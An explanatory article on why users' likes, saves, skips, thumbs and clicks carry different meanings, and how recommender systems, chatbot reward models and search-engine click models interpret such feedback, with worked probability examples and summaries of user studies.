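# What likes, saves, thumbs and regenerations mean to different users, and what models learn from them

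## How can one feedback action mean different things?

Online services record feedback actions, which are the things users do in response to an item or an answer. In a social media feed, a user can click on a post, like it, save it, share it or skip it. A chatbot's answer usually has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and often a button for requesting another answer to the same prompt (a regeneration). Companies use the records to choose what each person sees next and to train the models that write a chatbot's answers.

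The companies want to know whether an item or answer satisfied the person who received it. No system can observe satisfaction directly, only actions, and people take the same action for different reasons. Someone may like a video because they enjoyed it or because a friend made it, and may save an article because it is a favourite or because they want to check a doubtful claim. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022) raised this problem for recommender systems, the software that picks and orders posts, videos or products for each user. The paper observed that such systems typically apply one fixed combination of signals to everybody, although a given signal can mean anything from satisfaction to active dislike.

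### How an action becomes training data

A feed has far more material to choose from than anyone could look at. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a guide for platforms and policymakers, describes the usual sequence. The platform removes items that break its rules, selects candidates, scores each one for the particular user, and then adjusts the order, for instance to avoid repetition. Feedback actions matter most at the scoring step, where a model trained on past behaviour predicts how likely the user is to take each action on each candidate. The system combines these predictions into that candidate's score.

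X, formerly Twitter, has published the formula for its "For You" feed. In the version of May 2026 a model predicts the probability of fifteen actions, among them a like, a reply, a repost, a click and a block. The score is then

score = Σ (weight of the action × probability of the action),

with positive weights for actions such as likes and shares, and negative weights for blocks, mutes and reports.

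Such a system calculates its probabilities separately for each user. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, a page updated in June 2026, the prediction that someone will like a post draws on how many likes that person gave to posts on the topic in the last 30 days and to the post's author in the last three months. X's published formula, however, gives a like the same weight whoever the user is. A feed can therefore predict very well whether a particular user will like a post without estimating how much evidence that user's like provides.

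Chatbot developers usually use these actions as labels to train a reward model, which predicts approval. They then use its scores to train another model or to select among that model's outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate answers, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and training makes the chatbot more likely to produce answers that score well. At first, most of these people were paid annotators, but companies have since added ordinary users' reactions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT among the reward signals used for an April 2025 update, which the company soon withdrew.

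*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used the Love Reaction to train its Meta AI chatbot. The Love Reaction is a heart that users can attach to a response by pressing and holding it, and only about 0.1% of responses receive one. The team labelled responses with a heart as 1 and those without as 0, then trained a classifier to predict the label, using a million examples, 10% of which had hearts. They used the classifier's score as one of three rewards, alongside helpfulness and safety, to train new versions of the chatbot.

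Han and colleagues tested whether this had worked with an A/B test, which gives different versions of a product to random groups of users and compares what the groups do. The version with the strongest push towards hearts received 28% more of them. But because the model had learned to elicit hearts, the increase could not show whether users were any more satisfied. The researchers did have some evidence beyond the number of hearts. New users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. That is a correlation across the whole population, so hearts could still mean very different things to different users.

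Training pipelines also differ in how they interpret a missing action. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) gives an early example from Chai Research, whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. One labelling rule for its reward models marked every response that a user had regenerated as unsatisfactory and every other response as acceptable. Meta, by contrast, counted a missing action against the response.

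Each company applied its rule to every user in the same way. A training example at Meta contained up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the response and the label, but no information about who had pressed the heart or why. Such facts are hidden context, meaning that they affect the feedback but are missing from the training data. A pooled model is one that treats a feedback action as having the same meaning for every user.

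### Implicit and explicit feedback

Researchers have long divided feedback into explicit and implicit. Explicit feedback is a judgement the user gives on purpose, such as a star rating or a survey answer. Implicit feedback is behaviour, such as a click or the time spent on a page, from which a system infers a preference the user did not state. Explicit feedback is easier to interpret, but it takes effort and few people give it. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (Li, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that found these people tend to be the more expressive users. Implicit feedback is plentiful because people produce it by using the service.

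Likes and thumbs don't fit well into either explicit or implicit feedback, and researchers classify them differently. *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (Decker, 2025), a thesis that gives the textbook definitions, counts both as explicit. Li and colleagues count likes as implicit, and Han and colleagues do the same for heart reactions. The disagreement is understandable, because people press a thumbs-up on purpose but the button does not record what they approve of. That has to be inferred, and it could be the facts in the answer, its kindness, or just that the conversation has reached a good place to stop.

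Users can also give implicit feedback deliberately. Li and colleagues interviewed 34 users of platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, and found that many use supposedly passive behaviour to steer the algorithm, which they call intentional implicit feedback. Twenty described ignoring or swiping past posts for this purpose and fourteen described clicking on posts, while only two described liking them. The sample was small and mostly aged 18 to 25, so the counts don't show how common each practice is elsewhere, but they do show that a skip can be either a deliberate message or a reflex, depending on the person.

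The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Taxonomy of User Signals* (2025) offers a finer description, with scales in place of the two classes:

- **Impulsive to deliberate** concerns the user's state of mind. Resharing a link without opening it is near the impulsive end, and filling out a survey near the deliberate one.
- **Effortless to onerous** concerns the work involved. A click costs almost nothing, and a long comment takes time.
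- **Inferred to stated** is the old distinction between implicit and explicit feedback, as a matter of degree.
- **Ambiguous to clear** concerns how confidently anyone can tell what the action indicates.

These scales often go together, but not always. The taxonomy classes an upvote as effortless, as a stated preference and as ambiguous. A purchase is also a stated preference but ambiguous, because people buy things on impulse. A bookmark is a deliberate action, but a person may save a dubious article in order to check it, and a system that treats that bookmark as approval will be wrong. An action's place on the scales also depends on who takes it, so a list of actions cannot settle every case. Moehring and colleagues grant in a footnote that a long comment, normally a sign of reflection, may come from a user who is ranting impulsively.

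Engineers had a method for handling doubtful evidence well before this taxonomy. In *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (2008), Hu, Koren and Volinsky built a recommender for television shows from viewing records alone. They pointed out that a purchase may be a gift, and that a television may be on while the viewer is asleep. They also did not think that the number of viewings measures how much someone likes a show, since a person may watch a favourite film once and a decent series every week.

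Their solution was to split the record into two quantities. The preference p is 1 if the user has watched any of the show and 0 if not. The confidence in that preference is

c = 1 + αr,

where r is the number of times the user has watched the show and α is a constant, which worked well at 40. A show that the user has never watched thus has a confidence of 1, a show watched once has 41, and a show watched twice has 81. When the model fits its predictions to the preferences, it multiplies each squared error by c, so that a mistake about a regular viewer costs more than a mistake about somebody who may never have heard of the show.

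Hu and colleagues therefore treated behaviour as evidence of varying strength rather than as a rating. But α is the same for all users, and more viewing can only strengthen the conclusion that the user likes the show, so the formula cannot represent a person whose action is evidence against the item.

### Feedback habits

Two probabilities describe what an action means when a given person takes it: the probability that the person takes it when satisfied, P(action | satisfied), and the probability that they take it when not satisfied, P(action | not satisfied). Together, these are that user's feedback habit. *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (2024), a theoretical paper on learning from feedback when the reward is hidden, starts from the same idea, that users of recommender systems behave differently even when the underlying reward is the same.

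A feedback action is evidence of satisfaction if the user is more likely to take it when satisfied than when dissatisfied, and evidence of dissatisfaction if the reverse is true. If the user is equally likely to take it in either case, it is evidence of neither.

Some users differ in taste but use the like button in the same way. One person enjoys cooking videos and another enjoys chess videos, and both may press like equally often on the videos they enjoy. Personalised recommendation is designed to handle such differences in taste.

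People also differ in how readily they give feedback. One user might like 60% of satisfying items and 30% of the rest, while another likes 6% and 3%. Both are twice as likely to like an item if it satisfies them, so a like is equally good evidence from either person. But a missing like is stronger evidence from the first user. If half of all items satisfy each user, a missing like lowers the chance of satisfaction from 50% to 36% for the first user and only to 49% for the second. With an action as rare as Meta's heart, most of the missing ones carry hardly any information.

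An action can also mean the opposite of approval when people use it for another purpose, as when a reader saves what looks doubtful. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from search engines that place an AI-written overview above the ordinary results. In traditional search, more than 30 seconds on a page counts as a good sign. Below an overview, the same visit may be a bad sign about the overview, because it left the question unanswered, or a good one, because it made the user curious to learn more. Wang and colleagues offer this as an argument and do not report how often each case occurs. In their example, the user's purpose may also change from one search to the next, which is a reason not to treat a feedback habit as a fixed trait, since the same person may have different habits at work and at home.

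### A worked example

In a hypothetical app, a single heart button also saves the item to a list for later. Three people use it differently, with rates made up for illustration. A generous user presses it for 60% of the items that satisfy them and 30% of those that don't. A sparing user presses it for 5% of satisfying items and 0.5% of the others. The third user saves items they have doubts about and want to check, and presses it for 20% of satisfying items and 40% of the others.

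Bayes' rule gives the chance that an item satisfied the user, once the app has recorded a heart:

odds of satisfaction after the action = odds before × P(action | satisfied) / P(action | not satisfied).

Suppose half of all items satisfy each user, so the odds before the action are even. For the generous user, the ratio is 60 to 30, so the odds become two to one, or a 67% chance of satisfaction. The same calculation gives the other rows.

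| User | Heart if satisfied | Heart if not satisfied | Ratio | Chance of satisfaction after a heart | Chance of satisfaction without a heart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 60% | 30% | 2 | 67% | 36% |
| Sparing | 5% | 0.5% | 10 | 91% | 49% |
| Saves to check | 20% | 40% | 0.5 | 33% | 57% |
| Pooled, equal numbers of each | 28.3% | 23.5% | 1.2 | 55% | 48% |

For a user who saves things to check, a heart lowers the chance that the item satisfied them, and the absence of a heart raises it. How low the chance falls depends on the starting point. If 80% of items satisfied this user, a heart would lower the chance to 67%, so most of the saved items would still be good. A reversed sign means that the action makes satisfaction less likely than one would have estimated without seeing it.

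The bottom row shows what a pooled model would learn if each type of user made up a third of the population and saw the same number of items. Averaging the three types' habits gives 55%, barely better than the model's starting estimate of 50% with no feedback. The average is correct, since 55% of all hearts in this app come from satisfied users, but it is wrong for each of the three types. More data of the same kind would only increase the model's confidence in 55%.

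The average also gives the most weight to the users who press the heart most often. In the example, the generous user supplies 58% of the hearts, the user who saves things to check supplies 39%, and the sparing user, whose heart is by far the best evidence, supplies less than 4%.

It is hard to correct for these differences by keeping a separate row of the table for each person, because the columns depend on satisfaction and the app records only hearts. If half of all items are satisfying, the user who saves things to check presses the heart on 30% of them overall, counting both satisfying and unsatisfying items. So would someone with the opposite habit, who presses it on 40% of satisfying items and 20% of the rest. Their heart counts would look the same, although a heart implies a 33% chance of satisfaction for the first user and 67% for the second.

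## Why do people like, save, share and skip?

Researchers have studied why people take these actions by asking them directly, or by combining a survey with a record of what the same people did. The differences they find may be lasting differences between people, or may only reflect what each person came for that day. Many of the studies observed each person only once, which isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

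A service could learn a stable personal habit once and apply it to everything that person does later, but if the meaning of a like or skip depends on the occasion, the service has to work out the purpose of each visit.

### What people say about likes and favourites

Hayes, Carr and Wohn (2016), in *One Click, Many Meanings*, held focus groups with 25 people and interviewed 26 to learn why people give one-click responses, such as Facebook's Like and Twitter's Favorite, and how they interpret the ones they receive. They distinguish faithful from ironic uses, following adaptive structuration theory, an account of how people take up new technology. A use is faithful if it follows the designers' purpose, as when someone clicks Like because they like the post, and ironic if it departs from that purpose.

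Hayes and colleagues found both, and concluded that a like may indicate as much about the user's relationship with the poster as about the post. If someone likes a holiday photo because their cousin posted it, the like is good evidence that they want to acknowledge the cousin's posts, but poor evidence that they want more holiday photos. Focus groups and interviews can show that people use likes in these ways, but not how common each use is or whether a given person sticks to one.

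Facebook later added Reactions such as Love and Angry alongside the Like. *Assessing the cognitive and communicative properties of Facebook Reactions and Likes* (2020) reports a survey of 255 people aged 18 to 24 about what they mean by each. Respondents described every response except Angry as more literal than not, with Like and Love the most literal. They also described Reactions as more deliberate and less automatic than Likes, even though Like was among the most literal. The survey compares averages for each button, so it doesn't show whether meanings differ between users or occasions.

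Twitter's help page said that users could press the favourite button, which showed a star until 2015, to let an author know they liked a tweet or to save the tweet for later. Meier, Elsweiler and Wilson (2014), in *More than Liking and Bookmarking?*, surveyed 606 Twitter users, of whom 395 knew about the button and 290 had used it. The researchers asked people why they favourited tweets in general. They also asked each person to paste in the last tweet they had favourited and explain why, since people can often explain a recent choice better than their habits.

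The 331 usable answers produced a list of 25 motives. Liking came up in 206 answers and bookmarking in 75. Forty described wordless communication, such as agreeing with somebody, showing that one had read a message or ending a conversation. One respondent had asked a question, received several answers and favourited them all to avoid replying. Thirteen answers mentioned competitions that people could enter by favouriting a tweet, and three people had pressed the star by accident. People often had more than one reason, with an average of 1.6 motives per answer.

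Users also disagreed about how much a favourite meant compared with a retweet, which passes the tweet on to one's own followers. In 13 answers it meant less, and in two it meant more. A ranking formula with fixed weights, like the one X publishes, puts the two in the same order for everybody.

Meier and colleagues describe the motives as inconsistent both between users and within them. The answers clearly differ between users, but the evidence that a single user's motives vary is weaker, because each person answered only two questions about their reasons, one of them general.

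In November 2015 Twitter replaced the star with a heart and renamed favourites "likes". Bucher and Helmond (2017), in *The Affordances of Social Media Platforms*, report the company's explanation that the star could confuse newcomers and that a heart was more expressive. Many existing users disagreed. One wrote that a favourite had meant agreement, that a tweet was funny but not worth retweeting, or that the conversation could end there. Another had used it to mark tweets to look at later. A third was now afraid to press the button in case somebody got the wrong idea.

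Complaints picked from Twitter can't show how many people changed their behaviour. But the third user's worry illustrates a problem for any model trained on records from before the change. If people stop pressing a button because its icon has become embarrassing, they will appear in the logs to have lost interest in the content.

### What people save and share

Pinterest is a site where people collect images and links, called pins, on themed boards. For *Predicting Intent Using Activity Logs*, Cheng, Lo and Leskovec (2017) invited visitors to answer a short survey on arrival, and 5,933 did. The survey asked whether they had come with a goal in mind and when they planned to act on what they found. The researchers then matched the answers to the site's logs, focusing on the first ten minutes of each visit.

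People saved less when they planned to act soon. Those who planned to act within two days saved 1.3 pins on average, compared with 2.1 for those whose plans were at least a week off and 1.9 for those who were unsure or had no plans to act. But people with short-term plans clicked through to the original web page more often, 0.96 times compared with 0.70 for everyone else. Of the pins they opened for a closer look, 20% were ones they had saved earlier, compared with 10% for people with long-term plans.

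This makes sense if people save things as reminders for later. Someone cooking tonight uses the recipe right away, while someone planning a party next month saves it. A model that treats saves as a measure of interest would score tonight's cook as less interested than the party planner.

The effect of timing also varied by topic. Among visitors interested in food, those with long-term plans saved almost twice as many pins as those with short-term plans (2.4 against 1.3). Among visitors interested in fashion, the figures were 2.1 and 1.9, too close to establish a difference. Across the whole site, the effect of timing was modest compared with the variation among visitors. Cheng and colleagues surveyed one visit per person, so they compared different people who had different plans that day. Since the same person may cook tonight and plan a holiday tomorrow, the result probably reflects occasions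 more than types of people.

Sharing has an audience, which saving usually lacks. In *The “Expression Gap”*, Das Sarma, Si and colleagues (2014) compared what some 950,000 eBay users shared on social networks with what they viewed and bought. They left out sellers, who have an obvious reason to share their own goods. For each buyer, they calculated the proportion of shares, page views and purchases in each of 39 product categories. They then measured how far the proportions for shares were from those for page views and purchases.

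Some distance between a person's shares and their private behaviour would arise by chance, because someone who shares only a few items cannot cover all of their interests. The researchers therefore simulated shares for each person by drawing at random from the categories that person had viewed or bought. The real shares were further from private behaviour than the simulated ones. The gap shrank only a little when the researchers combined views and purchases in the proportion that best suited each user.

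This comparison uses the same user's public and private actions, pooled over months, so differences in taste between people can't fully explain the gap. The gap also doesn't mean that people disliked what they shared. Someone might share a toy for a friend with a small child, or a car they admire but can't afford. Both shares are sincere, but a shop would be wrong to treat them as signs of what the person wants to buy.

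### Clicks on things people do not want

People click before they have seen the content, so a click often reflects what they expect from it. Lu, Zhang and Ma (2018) found in *Between Clicks and Satisfaction* that news readers sometimes clicked on articles they strongly disliked.

Whether people like an article depends partly on how well it is written. In *Quality Effects on User Preferences and Behaviors in Mobile News Streaming* (2019), participants said which topics interested them and then read lists of better and worse articles on a phone. They liked the low-quality articles less, especially when the topic interested them. Interest in a topic presumably also makes people more likely to click, so the readers most likely to open a poor article may also be the most disappointed by it.

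Apart from differences between articles and occasions, some people consistently read more slowly than others. If a system uses reading time to correct for bad clicks, it can mistake a slow reader for an absorbed one. *User Modeling with Click Preference and Reading Satisfaction for News Recommendation* (2020) therefore proposes a measure of reading speed specific to each reader.

People sometimes continue with an item after they have begun to doubt it. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) names two such states. Hesitation is uncertainty, with some mental effort, before a person decides whether they are interested. Tolerance is continuing with something unwanted that they started out of curiosity, even after realising that it doesn't interest them. Two surveys, of 6,644 and 3,864 people, described concrete situations such as watching a video at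 high speed or clicking on a product without buying it. Hesitation was nearly universal, which suggests that it is a state most people pass through rather than a trait of certain users.

Zou and colleagues then looked for signs of tolerance in data from shopping and short-video platforms. Users who showed more tolerance, such as by watching only a little of many videos, were less active. In a field experiment on a video platform with millions of users, the team stopped treating these views as ordinary signs of interest when training the recommender. The share of users who returned the next day rose by up to 0.67%. This is good evidence that the earlier treatment had been reducing return visits, but weaker evidence about satisfaction because, as the researchers acknowledge, people also return out of habit or for lack of an alternative.

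Asking people in advance what interests them solves only part of the problem. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the stated interests of 698 users of a news recommender with their clicks. The category a person clicked on most was among their stated interests in 77% of cases. But the overall match was only moderate, at 0.45 on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same mix of categories). Stated interests reflected people's main leanings better than the range of what they read or how their reading changed with the situation.

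### The same behaviour with different intentions

Mehrotra and colleagues at Spotify studied whether knowing why someone had opened the app would help to interpret what they did on its home screen, which shows rows of recommended music. *User Intents and Satisfaction with Slate Recommendations* (2021), a summary by the company's researchers, describes how they combined face-to-face interviews, a large in-app survey and cluster analysis to find out why listeners opened the app. The reasons included finding background music, discovering something new to play immediately, saving music for later and exploring an artist in depth.

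In *Intent-Satisfaction Modeling*, Bénédict, Odijk and de Rijke (2023) repeated Mehrotra and colleagues' Spotify study on video and compared the two services. On Spotify, people who wanted to discover new music tended to play fewer songs for less time, which looks like an unsuccessful visit in a log. People exploring an artist tended to play songs for longer. Mehrotra and colleagues predicted satisfaction more accurately when their model included the listener's intention as well as their behaviour.

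The video study took place on Videoland, a Dutch streaming service with a little over a million users. Visitors using a web browser had a 20% chance of seeing a survey after seven seconds on the homepage. About 3% of those who saw it responded, and 2,632 people answered both questions, one about their satisfaction with the homepage and one about their reasons for using it. The researchers sorted the reasons into two groups:

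- **Decisive** viewers arrived knowing what they wanted, such as the next part of a series, live television, an episode they had missed or a particular title.
- **Explorative** viewers were looking for something new or for a genre, or were using their watchlist.

The groups describe intentions, and a person can have both at once. Respondents ticked 2.18 reasons each on average.

People who came to continue a series used the interface least, yet watched a lot. People looking for something new watched many trailers and tried many features, but didn't watch more than others overall. So a long search through the homepage is normal for someone browsing, but probably a sign of trouble for someone who only wants the next episode. A further result fits this: the researchers built a separate model for each intention, and the one for people continuing a series was the best at identifying dissatisfied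 users.

People exploring Spotify played songs, whereas people exploring Videoland clicked around, probably because a listener can try a dozen songs in the time it takes to watch one episode. Playing an item is therefore a weaker sign of commitment on a music service than on a video service, even when the same person is exploring both.

On Videoland, knowing the intention helped less than it had on Spotify. A standard statistical model predicted whether a user would give one of the two highest ratings with 81% accuracy, whether or not it included the user's intention. Including the intention did help identify the users who gave the lowest rating. But Bénédict and colleagues collected the ratings after only seven seconds on the homepage, before most of the behaviour that the model used to predict them, so the study is a poor test of how much intention matters to the experience of a whole visit.

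The survey may also have changed what people did. Videoland users normally added 0.03 items per visit to their watchlists, but respondents who reached the question about intentions added 0.09. The researchers suspect that watchlist users were more willing to respond, or that some people learned about the watchlist from the survey.

Both studies matched one visit to one survey response, so they don't show whether the same person is decisive on one day and explorative on another. However, the intentions, such as catching up on a missed episode, sound much more like passing purposes than permanent traits.

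### A skip in three situations

Spotify's *Understanding recommendations* lists skipping among the actions that influence a listener's "taste profile", the company's estimate of what that person likes. People skip songs they dislike, but they also skip when they are looking for a particular song, or when they are sampling and have heard enough to form an opinion. Li and colleagues found in interviews that some people also skip to steer the algorithm.

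Suppose one listener plays music in three situations in a week and likes half of the songs in each. The rates are again made up for illustration. While working, she plays background music and skips only what annoys her. In the car, she looks through an album for a song whose title she has forgotten and skips nearly everything else. At the weekend, she samples new releases, skipping most songs partway through and returning later to those she liked.

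| Situation | Skips if she likes the song | Skips if she doesn't | Chance that she likes a skipped song |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background music | 5% | 60% | 8% |
| Looking for one song | 98% | 98% | 50% |
| Sampling new releases | 70% | 90% | 44% |
| All three, equal numbers of songs | 57.7% | 82.7% | 41% |

A skip is strong evidence of dislike when a listener is working, weak evidence when she is sampling, and no evidence when she is searching for a song. A skip in the car does show that the song was no use to her at that moment, but it would be a mistake to treat that as evidence of her taste and stop recommending the album.

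The bottom row shows what a service would learn if it modelled this listener individually but ignored the situation. It would be wrong about her in all three situations, and badly wrong about background music, where her skips are most informative. Interpreting skips differently for each person therefore isn't enough if the same person skips for different reasons.

### How stable are people's habits?

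The Pinterest study allows a rough comparison of what a service can learn from knowing the person and from watching the visit. Cheng and colleagues trained models to predict whether a visitor had come with a specific goal. They scored each model by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen visitor with a goal above one without. Random guessing would score 0.5. Models using age, gender and other demographic facts scored 0.56, and those using past activity on the site scored 0.66. Models using the first ten minutes of the current visit scored 0.77, and adding all the other data raised that only to 0.78.

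People's past behaviour thus helped somewhat to predict why they had come this time, so their purposes were not entirely random between visits. Data from the current visit predicted their purpose much better, and once the model had it, history added almost nothing. These findings are only about why people came, and two people with the same purpose could still use the save button differently.

The eBay data offer weak evidence that people differ in what they share. Das Sarma and colleagues looked for the mix of page views and purchases that best matched each person's shares. Views alone matched best for roughly 30 to 40% of users, and purchases alone for a similar proportion. Perhaps some people share what they browse and others share what they buy, but the dataset held only several million shares for nearly a million users. With a handful of shares each, many people would best match views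 alone or purchases alone by chance.

The strongest evidence for stable habits comes from Twitter's old star button, which marked a tweet as a favourite. For *Classifying Twitter Favorites*, Gorrell and Bontcheva (2014) collected 15,178 favourites from 382 randomly chosen users and sorted the English ones into five types. About 60% were likes, where the user seemed to appreciate the tweet itself. Another 15% were bookmarks, where the tweet pointed to something elsewhere, and 14% were part of a conversation. In 9%, users had favourited their own tweets, and in 2%, a tweet that praised them.

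Most people had a preferred type. Half of the users put at least 75% of their favourites in one type. If every user had the average of about 33 English favourites, drawn from the same overall mix, only around one in twenty would have reached that level by chance. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because users with only a few favourites would reach it more easily. The likers also pressed the star more often than the bookmarkers, so they would have dominated a pooled model.

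Gorrell and Bontcheva considered asking people why they had pressed the star, but judged from the tweets instead so that they could cover many more of them. In a check on 688 favourites, independent coders agreed on the type 92% of the time, so the types are easy to recognise. It is less certain that they match people's reasons. A tweet with a link to an article would normally count as a bookmark, even if the user pressed the star to please whoever posted it. Someone who mainly follows news accounts would then look like a consistent bookmarker because of what they read, whatever their reasons for pressing the star.

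That may be why the two Twitter studies seem to disagree. Meier and colleagues asked for reasons and found them inconsistent, while Gorrell and Bontcheva classified tweets and found that most users kept largely to one type. Both could be right if people favourite similar tweets for different reasons. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same people about many of their likes or saves, over several weeks and in different situations.

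## How did web search learn to interpret clicks?

Search engines were learning from clicks years before social media had like buttons. Developers can pay experts to judge each result's relevance, meaning how well it meets the need behind the query, but clicks are far cheaper. Hager's thesis, *Advancing Neural Click Models for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026), describes clicks as both noisy and biased. Noise, such as an accidental click, tends to average out with more data, but bias remains because it pushes clicks in the same direction in search after search. Much of the research therefore tries to estimate and remove the bias.

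### Clicks as comparisons

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) used an eye tracker to find out which results people look at before they click. They asked Cornell students to answer ten questions with Google, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is. The first phase produced usable eye recordings from 29 students, and the second from 16. In the second phase, the researchers secretly changed the order of the results for some students. One group saw Google's own order, another saw the top two results swapped, and a third saw the whole page in reverse. None of the students suspected that the results had been changed.

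In the first phase, students looked at the top two results about equally often but clicked on the first far more, perhaps only because Google puts the better result first. To check, the researchers had independent judges rank the results by how promising their summaries looked, then counted clicks in the groups that had seen the normal and swapped orders. When the judges preferred the first result, students clicked on it alone 34 times and on the second alone twice. When the judges preferred the second, students still clicked on the first alone 15 times and on the second alone 9 times.

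Joachims and colleagues call this trust bias, meaning that people click on the top result partly because the search engine put it there. The counts come from only eleven students, so they are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. The size may also change over time. A later eye-tracking study is titled *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*.

Clicks also depended on the other results on the page. Students who saw the results in reverse order clicked less often, 0.64 times per query compared with 0.80, and the results they chose were less relevant on average. They were picking the best results on a bad page, so a click doesn't show that a result is good in absolute terms.

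The researchers proposed reading clicks as comparisons instead. If someone clicks on the third result but not the second, they probably saw both and preferred the third. The same rule applies to every unclicked result above a clicked one. In the first phase, these comparisons agreed with the judges 80.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 89.5% for agreement between two judges. Swapping or reversing the results did not significantly change the rule's accuracy. A follow-up by Joachims's group, *Evaluating the accuracy of implicit feedback from clicks and query reformulations*, found that such comparisons also hold between results from different queries when a person rewords a search several times.

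The rule produces no comparison from a click on the top result, and every comparison it does produce contradicts the current order. Chapelle and Zhang (2009) point out in *A Dynamic Bayesian Network Click Model for Web Search Ranking* that a system trained on such pairs tends to learn the reverse of the ranking in use. Comparing each clicked result with the next one down would avoid this, but Joachims and colleagues calculated that a user who blindly clicked the first result every time would then appear to agree with the judges in 62.4% of cases.

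### The position-based model

The alternative is to use a click model, a mathematical description of how people come to click, to infer relevance from clicks. The simplest, the position-based model, assumes that people click only on results they have examined, and that whether they examine a result depends only on its rank. It also assumes that whether they click on a result they have examined depends only on how attractive it is for that query.

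A click could in principle happen with or without examination, so its probability has two parts:

P(click) = P(examined) × P(click | examined) + P(not examined) × P(click | not examined).

By the first assumption the second part is zero. What remains is

P(click) = P(examined at this rank) × attractiveness.

Suppose users click the result at rank 1 in 18% of searches and the result at rank 5 in 9%, but they examine rank 1 in 90% of searches and rank 5 in only 30%. The attractiveness of the rank 1 result is then 0.18 / 0.90 = 0.20, and that of the rank 5 result is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30. The lower result is better even though it gets half as many clicks, so the search engine should move it up.

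The 90% and the 30% are hard to find because the engine records clicks, not eye movements. Chapelle and Zhang explain that the click rate at each rank is a poor substitute because engines already put better results higher. A high click rate at rank 1 therefore reflects both more attention and better results. An engine can separate the two by shuffling the results in a small share of searches. Every rank then holds equally good results on average, so any difference in clicks comes from position. The drawback is that some people get a badly ordered page.

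Engineers can also estimate examination probabilities and attractiveness from ordinary logs with the expectation-maximisation algorithm. It starts with a guess for each value. For each unclicked result, it uses these guesses to calculate the probability that the person examined the result and the probability that the result would have attracted them. It then updates the guesses to fit these probabilities, and repeats until the guesses stop changing. This works only if the positions of results vary enough in the logs.

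### Satisfaction after the click

In the position-based model, the other results on the page have no effect. The cascade model brings them in. It assumes that people read from the top, click on the first result that attracts them, and stop. A person reaches the third result only if the first two failed to attract them, so

P(click at rank 3) = (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × r₃,

where r is the attractiveness of the result at each rank. If r₃ is 0.3 and the two results above it each have an attractiveness of 0.1, the third receives clicks in 24% of searches. If the two above each have 0.5, it receives clicks in only 7.5%, although the result itself is no different.

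The cascade model allows one click per search, so it has no explanation for people who click twice. It also treats every click as a success. Chapelle and Zhang, who worked at Yahoo, dropped both restrictions. Their model, a dynamic Bayesian network, gives each result two probabilities, one for attracting a click and one for satisfying the person who clicked, because people click before they have seen the page. It describes a search in four steps:

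1. The person examines the first result.
2. They click on it with probability a, its attractiveness.
3. If they clicked, the page satisfies them with probability s, and they stop.
4. If they aren't satisfied, they go on to the next result with probability γ and otherwise give up.

The relevance of a result is then a × s, the probability that someone who examines it ends up satisfied. If a page with an exciting title gets clicks from half of the people who see it but satisfies only 30% of those who click, its relevance is 0.15. If a page with a dull title gets clicks from 30% and satisfies 90% of them, its relevance is 0.27. The position-based model would rank the exciting page first, while the new model would rank the dull one first.

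Chapelle and Zhang tested the model on 58 million search sessions from the British market. For results that had appeared both at rank 1 and lower down, they hid the sessions with the result at rank 1 and used the remaining sessions to predict its click rate at that rank. Their model was more accurate than the position-based and cascade models. This tested the model's estimates of attractiveness, but they acknowledge that its estimates of satisfaction are harder to check because the logs do not record satisfaction.

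The model infers satisfaction from what a person does after clicking a result. If they click another result further down, the first page they opened did not satisfy them. If they do nothing more, that page may have satisfied them, or they may have given up. The likelihood of each depends on γ, the person's perseverance.

Suppose a page satisfies half of the people who click on it, and the only result below it attracts clicks from half of those who examine it. If γ is 0.9, there is a 65% chance that someone who clicks nothing further was satisfied. For an impatient person with a γ of 0.4, the chance is only 56%, because impatient people often leave without finding what they wanted. Chapelle and Zhang used the same γ for everyone and set it to 0.9, the value that gave the best predictions. In a footnote, they write that it would be better to define perseverance separately for each user.

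Ma (2026), in *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User*, questions whether the point at which people stop looking through results reveals satisfaction at all. In this theoretical model, inspecting each result takes effort but also helps the user judge how good the rest of the page is likely to be. A user might stop after one result because they trusted the top result and never planned to look further, because it was so good that looking further was pointless, or because it was so poor that they gave up on the page. A mediocre result is the most likely to keep them looking.

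The log looks the same in all three cases, and Ma notes that more records of the same kind would not distinguish them. A purchase or completed booking would, because it shows that the person chose something. Clicks are therefore easier to interpret in shopping and hotel search than in general web search, where most searches end without a purchase or booking.

### Good abandonment

Someone who searches for tomorrow's weather can often read the forecast on the results page and leave satisfied without clicking anything. Researchers call this good abandonment. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, examined abandoned queries from three regions and judged whether the results page could have answered them. It could have answered a significant share, and that share was higher on phones than on computers.

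The models above cannot represent this. The dynamic Bayesian network even has a rule that a person who doesn't click on a result is not satisfied by it. If a result's summary gives the whole answer, fewer people click on the result, and the model estimates that it is unattractive. A search engine that ranked results by this estimate would move a helpful result down. AI-written overviews probably make the problem worse, since they answer more questions on the results page.

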